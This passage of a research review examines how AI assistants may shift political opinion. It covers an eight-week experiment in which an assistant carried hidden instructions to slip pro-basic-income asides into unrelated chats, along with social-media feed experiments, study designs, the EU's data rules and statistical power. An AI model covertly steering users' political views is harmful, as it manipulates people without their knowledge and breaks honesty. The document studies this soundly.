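The models were able to persuade people about a basic income. In a separate survey experiment, a single persuasive conversation on the subject moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Models can also persuade people when their instructions are hidden. During the first four weeks, the researchers had tested a different hidden instruction, to present social media as good for mental health, and paid people to discuss that subject. This instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with an instruction to be balanced.

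A more likely reason is that the covert arguments were brief asides. In the median conversation where the assistant raised a basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Short replies can persuade when the conversation is about the issue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, models that were limited to replies of about 50 words and to human writing speed still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 without those limits. But those participants spent around six exchanges on one policy, and could raise objections and get answers. Someone who asks for help with a household budget and gets two sentences on a basic income may not reply to them.

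More asides didn't produce a larger effect, though the experiment was a weak test of this. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find an opening for an aside. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. But if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment could easily have missed.

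People who heard the covert argument may also have differed from the average participant in the open conversation. They were people who talked to an assistant about jobs, taxes or money, and some may have thought harder about economic policy before the study began.

### Recent arguments and old ones

The open conversation also had the advantage that participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while people in the covert group might have last heard an argument weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect remained, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

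In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to roughly 0.13 to 0.15 SD over a month, still about twice the covert complier effect.

In the social media test, the effect faded among the same participants, from 0.17 SD during the test to 0.10 SD three weeks later. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for the next several weeks. By the final survey, nine weeks after the instruction ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. Nearly half of the people who encountered a mention of a basic income first did so in the last three weeks of the study, so they had less time to forget.

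Velez and colleagues also looked separately at people who had an opening for the argument shortly before the final survey:

| Latest opening | People | Effect of having the covert assistant | Effect on those who heard the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Within seven days | 1,834 | 0.059 SD | 0.087 SD |
| Any time or never | 2,566 | 0.034 SD | 0.068 SD |

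A fading effect would produce this pattern. The groups overlap, since everyone in the first row is also in the second. By rough arithmetic, the effect is about 0.04 SD for people whose latest opening came between one and seven days before the survey, and slightly below zero for people with no opening in the final week. The assistant is unlikely to have moved that last group in the wrong direction, so the negative figure is probably due to chance, which may have affected the other figures as much.

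The researchers caution that these estimates are not causal, because the groups depend on what people did after random assignment. Someone who discussed money with the assistant the day before the survey probably discusses it often, and may have heard more arguments in total or cared more about the subject. Either could produce a larger effect without any fading. The covert assistant could also have led some users to return to economic subjects, which would make its users with a recent opening less comparable with control users who had one. This second problem was probably minor, since people with and without the covert assistant averaged the same number of openings.

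Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to have the hidden instruction switched on either in the week before the survey or a month earlier, then comparing the two groups.

The 24-hour figure of 0.14 SD is about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. If that figure is accurate, timing could account for about half of what rarity doesn't explain, but a covert aside from the previous day would still have a much weaker effect than an open conversation.

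### What users noticed

In the final survey, people with the covert assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to call their assistant biased (by 0.12 SD) and to think it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). Each difference is a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so they can't tell whether suspicion grew over the eight weeks or came from a single clumsy remark.

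People with the covert assistant were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer from these stated intentions that covert persuasion could lose a company customers. During the eight weeks, users of the covert assistant sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted their assistant about as much. But the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay, so the experiment can't show how many would have stopped using a real product.

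The open conversation aroused far more suspicion, with people rating the assistant 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than in the chat about autumn. Both the attitude change and the suspicion were roughly ten times as large as with the covert assistant. Subtlety therefore seems to have reduced persuasion about as much as suspicion, although the estimate of the covert effect is too imprecise for an exact comparison.

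All participants had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. A similar warning roughly halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Everyone in this study read the warning, so it doesn't explain the difference between the covert and open effects, but both might have been larger without it.

### Whether single conversations overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies. Simon (2026) had already argued, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that turning the ability to persuade into real-world influence may be harder than it looks. A week before the eight-week study appeared, Tadepalli wrote that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. This lack of evidence is weaker support than an experimental result, because private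 conversations could change people's minds without leaving evidence an outsider would find.

The experiment's design supports the researchers' conclusion. They picked an issue on which opinion should be easy to move, paid people to use the assistant at least ten times a week, and nudged users towards economics when too few conversations turned to it. A company trying to change opinions on abortion would have far fewer chances to do so and would face firmer views. If the effect was small under these favourable conditions, it would probably be smaller in most real attempts of the same kind.

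Other features of the design may have reduced the effect. The assistant was told to be restrained, and it missed most of its opportunities to persuade. The researchers changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources. The experiment lasted only eight weeks, compared with the four years that some American towns had Fox News before the 2000 election.

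How much more a company could shift opinion by having its assistant mention a policy more often depends mainly on whether the effects of brief mentions accumulate, which the experiment doesn't settle. Suppose an assistant used half of its 18 opportunities and so mentioned a basic income nine times per person instead of about twice. If each mention had the same effect, the total effect would be about four times as large, or 0.14 SD. If people responded only to the first mention, the total would hardly change except among people who would otherwise have heard none.

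The conclusion is therefore well supported as a warning against applying the results of single conversations to everyone who uses an assistant. Even after allowing for how rare political conversations are, the predicted effect is 0.18 SD, while the measured effect was 0.034 SD. Forecasters who multiply a survey experiment's result by the share of users who discuss politics make the same mistake on a smaller scale, because they assume that a passing remark persuades as well as a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps in estimating the risk.

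The experiment is less informative about the largest effect a company could have on opinion. It tested one cautious strategy on volunteers who were more politically engaged than other voters. Among participants, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. The assistant also pushed each person away from their existing view, so the direction varied from person to person. A company promoting a cause would push everyone in the same direction, including the many users who already agreed.

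### Other studies of repeated use

Velez and colleagues gave people four weeks to get used to the assistant because familiarity and personal knowledge of the user might make it more persuasive. They found only weak evidence of this. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested personalisation in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, or one with no personal information.

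People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Feelings of closeness and ratings of competence and usefulness did not rise detectably faster with a personalised chatbot. In the first session, people with the personalised versions were less willing to take advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused this, because the version with a memory had nothing stored yet.

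These results suggest that repeated use may matter more than personal data in making people receptive to an assistant. But everyone in the study talked to a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise came from the conversations rather than from answering the same questions five times. The study also did not measure political beliefs, and someone who follows an assistant's advice about a quarrel with a friend won't necessarily adopt its view on taxes.

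A longer trial did find a change in people's beliefs about AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. After a month, belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points higher among people who had used the warmer versions. In a separate study where people had only one conversation with the chatbot, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

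This is some of the best evidence that repeated use can change a belief when a single conversation doesn't. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the people in the longer one may have differed in other ways. The belief was also unusually easy to encourage, because in every conversation, whatever the topic, a warm chatbot that jokes and claims to have feelings gives its user a reason to think it is conscious. The covert assistant had an opportunity to influence its users only when they mentioned money.

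In the same trial, people initially found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. A style of argument that works well in one conversation could likewise become less persuasive over a month, but the trial doesn't show whether this happens because Kirk and colleagues measured how much people liked the chatbot, not how much it persuaded them.

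Other studies are long enough but have the wrong comparison or the wrong outcome. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a language model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they said how much it had changed their opinion. Everyone talked to a model, so we can't tell what they would have thought without one. The 770 aren't typical even of the 2,644 people who registered, since most of those did not complete all four conversations.

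In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and found no overall effect of either on wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely or unhappy people used it more.

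### Broad slant and requests for advice

The eight-week experiment measured the effect of adding one hidden aim to an assistant. It can't detect a slant that the assistant already had, because all three groups were exposed to that same slant.

An unintended lean would also reach people differently. The covert assistant inserted an aside into a conversation about something else, whereas an unintended lean would appear in ordinary answers, when a user has asked about the subject and wants to read the reply. The AI-written history summaries that Dolan described changed readers' opinions under those conditions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) also found changes in opinion across a broad range of topics in 4,088 conversations with six language models. The changes resembled those in deliberative polls, in which a group of citizens answers questions about an issue before and after discussing it, but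 the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank only in the polls.

Both studies measured a single exposure. To test a broad lean over several weeks, researchers would need to give one group the ordinary assistant and another a version with its lean removed or reversed, then ask both groups for their opinions on many subjects, so they would not have to wait for a user to mention one policy. In the autumn sample, 5.75% of Claude conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues. At the covert group's rate of use, that would be nearly four such conversations per person in eight weeks. But they would be spread over many subjects, so the effect on any one opinion could be as small as the one Velez and colleagues found.

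Some people ask an assistant directly how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude advising a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. A person who asks for a recommendation has raised the subject, expects an opinion and may act on it within days. This is closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of asides, but the user has asked for help choosing and may not yet hold a view that the assistant would have to change.

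*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, came closer to everyday use. Around the November 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned California voters to answer questions about ballot measures using either a chatbot or a traditional digital voter guide. But the researchers supplied the questions, so the experiment can't show how many voters would have asked a chatbot unprompted.

An experiment that waited for people to ask for voting advice would have very few of them to study. Participants in the eight-week experiment had 202,521 conversations. In September 2026, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations. At that rate, only about 20 of the participants' conversations would have been requests for voting advice.

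## Experiments that depend on company data

An AI company would have plenty of such requests, since at the same rate 200 million conversations would include about 20,000 requests for voting advice. The company can also randomly assign users to different versions of a model, and its logs record who raised which subjects and what the model replied. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot platform to do this with about three thousand people. No AI company appears to have published an experiment of this kind on its users' political beliefs, so the closest precedent comes from social media.

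### Three changes to the feed

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics. Three of them changed what consenting users saw in their feeds for three months. One, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), switched off the algorithm that normally selects and orders posts and showed people the newest posts first. Another, also led by Guess, removed posts that other people had reshared. The third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), moved posts down the feed if they came from friends, groups or pages that shared the user's political leaning.

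| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram users | On Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, and almost half as much uncivil content |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 Facebook users | Less political news, and less from untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group |

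None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. The sample sizes for the last two changes come from Nyhan and colleagues and from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and that some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of seeing a different feed, spending less time on it, and spending more time on rival platforms. An experiment with assistants could have the same problem if users found a less slanted version duller and used it less.

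### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied the whole product instead of one feature. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others were offered $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks, so that both groups experienced deactivation. The study therefore compared people who were off the platform for the last five weeks with people who were back on it.

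Some people in the $150 group logged in anyway, but their daily use was about 83% lower than the control group's. Allcott and colleagues corrected for this to estimate the effect on people who left because of the payment (the complier effect).

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It also lowered their ability to recognise recent news events by 0.098 SD. But effects on people's positions on political issues were close to zero. For both platforms, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD in how far apart the two parties' supporters were on the issues, or in how legitimate people thought the election was.

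Leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. The estimate was not statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers used because they were testing many outcomes. But an effect of that size would matter in a close election, so the study doesn't rule out that Facebook had political influence.

The result also applies only to people willing to give up the platform for money. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to recruit the 19,857 participants, or about one in 530. The participants were more liberal and more politically engaged than other users, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

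The same partnership later studied political advertising. According to a Cato Institute brief on that work by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), advertisements on the two platforms had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes. The upper limit of the estimated effect was 30 net votes per $1,000 of campaign spending. Earlier research estimated about 6 for television, so the study couldn't rule out that online advertisements were several times more cost-effective.

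### Emergency changes to the algorithm

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group was using the algorithm, so its feed changed partway through the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

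Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed would have about 59. Without a 24% fall, it would have about 78 (59 / 0.76), or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The emergency changes could therefore account for nearly half of the original finding.

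This is only a rough calculation. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, so the changes probably affected only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. On the other hand, a surge in false claims after the election could have hidden part of the algorithm's effect.

The criticism affects what can be concluded from the experiment about Facebook in normal times. Random assignment still makes it a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the algorithm Meta was running that autumn. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. But if the usual algorithm promotes more inflammatory material, it could have a larger effect on attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they haven't shown a larger effect. *Science*, which published the original study,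 ran an editorial about the problem, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the deactivation study, because its treatment ended on 4 November, when the fall in untrustworthy news was only beginning. In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups still had an algorithmic feed, so the emergency changes presumably affected both.

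Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, although researchers register their plans in advance. A company that knew it was being studied could change its algorithm to look better. For an experiment with an AI assistant, the company would have to freeze both versions being compared, or keep a dated record of every change to the model, its standing instructions and how it searches the web.

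### What Meta controlled

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, was the partnership's independent observer for three years. He called the work trustworthy but said it should not be a model for future collaborations, in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He said the academics had "independence by permission". He was harsher in his printed commentary, where he concluded that such independence "is not independent at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*.

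The researchers have a good answer to part of this. The lead academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans before seeing the data, and had the final say on the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication. Wagner's objections mostly concern other stages of the work. Meta paid for the research and decided which changes to its products the academics could test, and it did not let them invent new features. The academics also never held the raw data, because they would have had to become temporary employees of Meta to get it.

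The researchers could miss data they didn't know to ask for. One team wanted records of who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had been evasive or there had been a misunderstanding.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. This order had an innocent explanation, since experiments were quicker to analyse than the project's other data. But the first headlines were about Facebook not changing people's politics. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went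 beyond the findings.

A company can influence what the public learns, without altering any result, by choosing which experiments to allow. For example, an AI company might let academics compare two of its models but refuse to build a version without the lean that both share.

### An experiment X did not run

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, about a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, which was the default.

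The table shows the average effects, in standard deviations, of being assigned to switch. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean a shift in the conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
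| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. If switching it off undid the effects of switching it on, the second column would show negative numbers of about the same size. About three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed, so the study should have detected such a reversal.

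Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists and would have kept seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed. People who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. They took the algorithm away from people who may have spent years following accounts it had recommended. But the two groups on X might also have responded differently because they were different kinds of people; for example, those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for personality traits they hadn't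 measured.

Because the researchers worked independently of X, they had to rely mostly on participants' reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so most or all of the time. The researchers also could not know whether X changed its algorithm during the study, so Bagchi and colleagues' criticism of the Facebook experiment could apply here too.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) depended even less on the company. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the researchers' software reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants, moving hostile partisan posts up or down, which affected how participants felt about the other party. Similar software could edit an assistant's answers before users saw them, but it could also add errors and delay replies.

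The asymmetry on X is another reason a ban on an AI assistant might reveal little. After losing access, users may keep the beliefs they picked up and go on reading websites the assistant recommended.

### Keeping some users on the old model

An AI company could avoid that problem with a random holdout. When it releases a new model, it would keep a small random share of users on the old one and survey both groups some months later. Comparing their answers would show how the new model's slant affected users' beliefs, because the holdout group would not have been exposed to it.

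Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100 million users and its new model leans towards rent control while the old one was neutral. The company keeps 1 million users (1%) on the old model for three months, then invites them and another million people with the new model to take a survey. In each group, 30,000 people answer. Support for rent control is 50% among those kept on the old model and 51% among those with the new one, so the intent-to-treat effect is 1 percentage point.

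In the company's logs, 20% of people with the new model received an answer that leaned towards rent control, and nobody in the holdout did. If the new model changed opinions on rent control only through those answers, the average effect on the people who received one (the complier effect) is the 1-point difference between the groups divided by 0.20, or 5 points. An outsider with only the survey answers could estimate the 1-point difference but not the complier effect.

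The company could also use its logs to focus on people who asked about housing before the release. The comparison would still be fair, because the new model can't have affected what people asked before then.

A new model differs from the old one in many ways besides its slant. It may be more useful, so people may use it more and ask it about new subjects. Researchers should therefore also compare opinions on topics where the two models give similar answers, such as nuclear power in the rent control poll. They should check whether satisfied users of the new model were more likely to answer the survey.

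A holdout estimates the effect of changing from one version to the next, so it can't detect a lean that both versions share. The company could create a third version without the lean, but the lean might already have changed long-standing users' beliefs, and removing it might not change them back.

### Inviting people to use an assistant

To measure a lean that every version shares, researchers need some people who don't use the assistant. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose people to invite, perhaps with a free subscription, and leave everyone free to accept or ignore the offer. They then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited:

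effect on people who use it because of the invitation = difference in belief / difference in use

Suppose 55% of invited people and 40% of the others use the assistant every week, and support for a policy is 0.6 points higher among all those invited than among the others. Dividing 0.6 by the difference in use, 0.15, gives an effect of 4 points on people who took up the assistant because of the invitation. Allcott and colleagues' payments worked the same way, except that they encouraged people to leave.

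The estimate covers the full effect of starting to use the assistant, including any slant shared by all its versions and any news people stop reading. But it applies only to the 15% whom the invitation persuaded, not to the 40% who would have used the assistant anyway and who probably include its heaviest users. The group that an invitation can persuade will also shrink as more people adopt assistants.

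The invitation must also affect opinions only through use of the assistant. An offer to "ask about your local candidates" might make people think about the candidates even if they never opened the app. A general offer avoids this but may produce few political questions, much as access alone changed little in Chen and Yang's experiment in China.

Outside researchers can run an encouragement design without a company's permission, but if they don't have its logs, they have to ask people how much they used the assistant and what answers they got.

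### What the EU's rules make available

AI companies don't currently publish data that links what an assistant told people to what those same people later believed. Anthropic releases counts of political conversations and the results of its own bias checks, and OpenAI describes influence operations that have used its models.

The EU's Digital Services Act could give researchers access to more data. It places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated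 as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. As of late 2026, it is the only assistant designated, and the extra duties do not yet apply to it.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes to data under Article 40 of the act. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and civic discourse. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. The second route is useful for studying social networks, where many posts are public, but less so for ChatGPT, where conversations are mostly private.

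It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part "that retrieves, not the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, and expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions. On either reading, a slant that comes from the websites ChatGPT cites would fall within the search function, but one the model learned in training might not if it appeared in an answer produced without a search.

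The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI search summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI how often people in each country ask about an election, which sources ChatGPT cites, and when the model changed. But Article 40(4) doesn't entitle them to have the company run an experiment. If OpenAI gives everyone the new model on the same day, its records will contain no randomly chosen group that kept the old one.

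### Consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, hiding some of their friends' positive or negative posts. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014, causing an outcry. They had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The journal later expressed concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

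The objection is that Facebook tried to change people's moods for research without giving them a chance to refuse. This objection applies at least as strongly to experiments on beliefs. Someone who asks an assistant about a ballot measure expects help, and has not agreed to let a researcher test which answer will change their vote.

Defenders of such experiments reply that companies change their products all the time without measuring the consequences. If a company may give a new model to everyone, it seems odd to forbid it from giving the model to 99% of users and comparing them with the rest. This is a good argument for a holdout, provided that both versions are fit for release and the old one has no known fault that the new one fixes. It doesn't justify adding a slant that nobody would otherwise have encountered. The argument also depends on untested releases being acceptable, and a critic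 could answer that companies should need permission for those too.

Researchers already distinguish between these cases. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, partly to minimise ethical concerns. Gauthier and colleagues switched an algorithm on, but most X users already had it. The results on X suggest that taking something away, though safer, may be less informative than adding it.

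The Meta studies asked for informed consent and went through an ethics review. Asking for consent can make the sample less representative, as the one-in-530 figure shows, because people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Orchinik and Rand found that warning people about persuasion can also weaken the effect under study. A company could reduce the sampling problem by assigning models at random as part of an ordinary release, then asking permission to survey people and link their answers to their logs. People could refuse the survey and the link, but they would not have agreed to the assignment.

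Elections call for more caution, because an experiment that changed enough votes would affect people who never took part. Allcott and colleagues concluded that their samples were far too small to have changed any election result. A company that gave half its users a deliberately slanted model could not be so confident. A 1% holdout would carry less risk, because the other 99% of users would receive the model they were going to get anyway.

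## The smallest shift that can be detected

In the invented holdout experiment, 30,000 people in each group answered the survey, and 51% of those with the new model supported rent control, compared with 50% of those with the old one. If the true difference were 1 point, an experiment of this size would get a statistically significant result only about seven times in ten. With 500 people in each group, it would fail to detect the difference more than nine times in ten.

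A study's statistical power is the probability that it finds an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Power calculations*, a guide from the poverty research network J-PAL, defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect that a study would find with that probability.

### How many people an experiment needs

For an experiment with two equal groups, the number of people follows from four steps:

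1. Measure the effect, d, in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the standard error, which is the typical distance by which chance throws the estimate off, is √(2/n).
2. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there were no effect, chance would push it that far only 5% of the time.
3. If there is an effect, the estimates from repeated studies form a bell curve around it, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% of estimates to pass the 1.96 mark, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors.
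4. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives n = 15.7 / d².

| True effect | Roughly the size of | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One openly persuasive conversation about a basic income | 120 |
| 0.2 SD | A "small" effect by a common rule of thumb | 390 |
| 0.05 SD | The shift among Twitter users after Elon Musk bought the site | 6,300 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 |
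| 0.01 SD | Targeted television advertisements on immigration and LGBTQ policy | 157,000 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. J-PAL notes that the rule of thumb in the second row comes from laboratory experiments on undergraduates. A researcher who relied on it would plan a study far too small to detect an assistant's everyday influence.

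The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the average effect, so a study needs many more people when few users see the persuasive content. If only half of a group sees it, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people as it would if everyone saw it. If one user in ten sees it, the study needs a hundred times as many.

### What earlier answers are worth

Most of the spread in people's opinions exists before an experiment begins. Someone who strongly favoured a basic income in July will probably favour it in September, whichever assistant they use. Researchers who asked in July can compare each September answer with the one they would have predicted, and this removes much of the noise. If earlier answers explain a share R² of the variation, the rule becomes

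n = 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d².

This is why the version of the formula in *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* (World Bank, Development Impact) uses only the variation left after such adjustments.

In the eight-week experiment, adjusting for earlier measures cut the standard error by more than half. The main comparison was between 1,154 people with the covert assistant and 1,412 without it. Without adjustment, the standard error would have been √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or about 0.040 SD. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier answers about a basic income, along with measures such as trust in the assistant, and reported a standard error of 0.018. Since (0.018 / 0.040)² is about 0.2, the earlier measures must have explained roughly four-fifths of the variation, and matching that precision without them would have taken about five times as many people. The researchers' social media test, which had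 about as many participants but no adjustment, had standard errors close to 0.04.

Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, showed that combining several such practices can make this kind of experiment much cheaper. But EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* points out that an earlier answer improves precision only when it strongly predicts the later one. Earlier answers would help less with an obscure judicial race or ballot measure, on which people have no settled view to report, and those are the contests in which voters most often ask an assistant for advice. Asking the same question again can also hide a real change if people remember their previous answer and repeat it.

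### An estimate below the study's own minimum

Even with this adjustment, the eight-week study's minimum detectable effect was 2.80 × 0.018, or about 0.05 SD, which is larger than the 0.034 SD it reported. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for movement only in the direction the assistant argued, but this lowers the minimum only to about 0.045 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a study like this one would get a significant result about 60% of the time.

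That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it limits what anyone can conclude from its statistical significance. To pass the one-sided test, an estimate had to exceed about 0.030 SD. If the true effect were 0.015 SD, any repeat of the study that reached significance would produce an estimate at least twice the true effect. Readers who hear only about significant results from small studies will therefore think effects are larger than they are. This is less of a concern here, because the researchers registered their main test in advance and finding no effect would have been just as interesting.

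The confidence interval, from 0.000 to 0.069 SD, is a better guide than the significance test. The study provides good evidence that the effect of this strategy was small, but weak evidence that it was above zero. For the imaginary vote on a basic income, the standard error was 1.36 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect was 3.8 points. Most people would consider a 2-point change in a referendum important, but this study would probably have failed to detect it.

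The researchers would have needed about 2.2 times as many participants to lower the smallest detectable shift in the main index to 0.034 SD. At the same response rate, they would have had to email about 11 million of the 12.1 million voters with usable addresses in the three states' files.

### Two polls

Pollsters face the same arithmetic when they compare one month with another. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the share of people who say yes, as Jakiela notes in *Power Calculations*. If that share is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided. A change of one percentage point is then 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02 SD, and

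15.7 / 0.02² ≈ 39,000.

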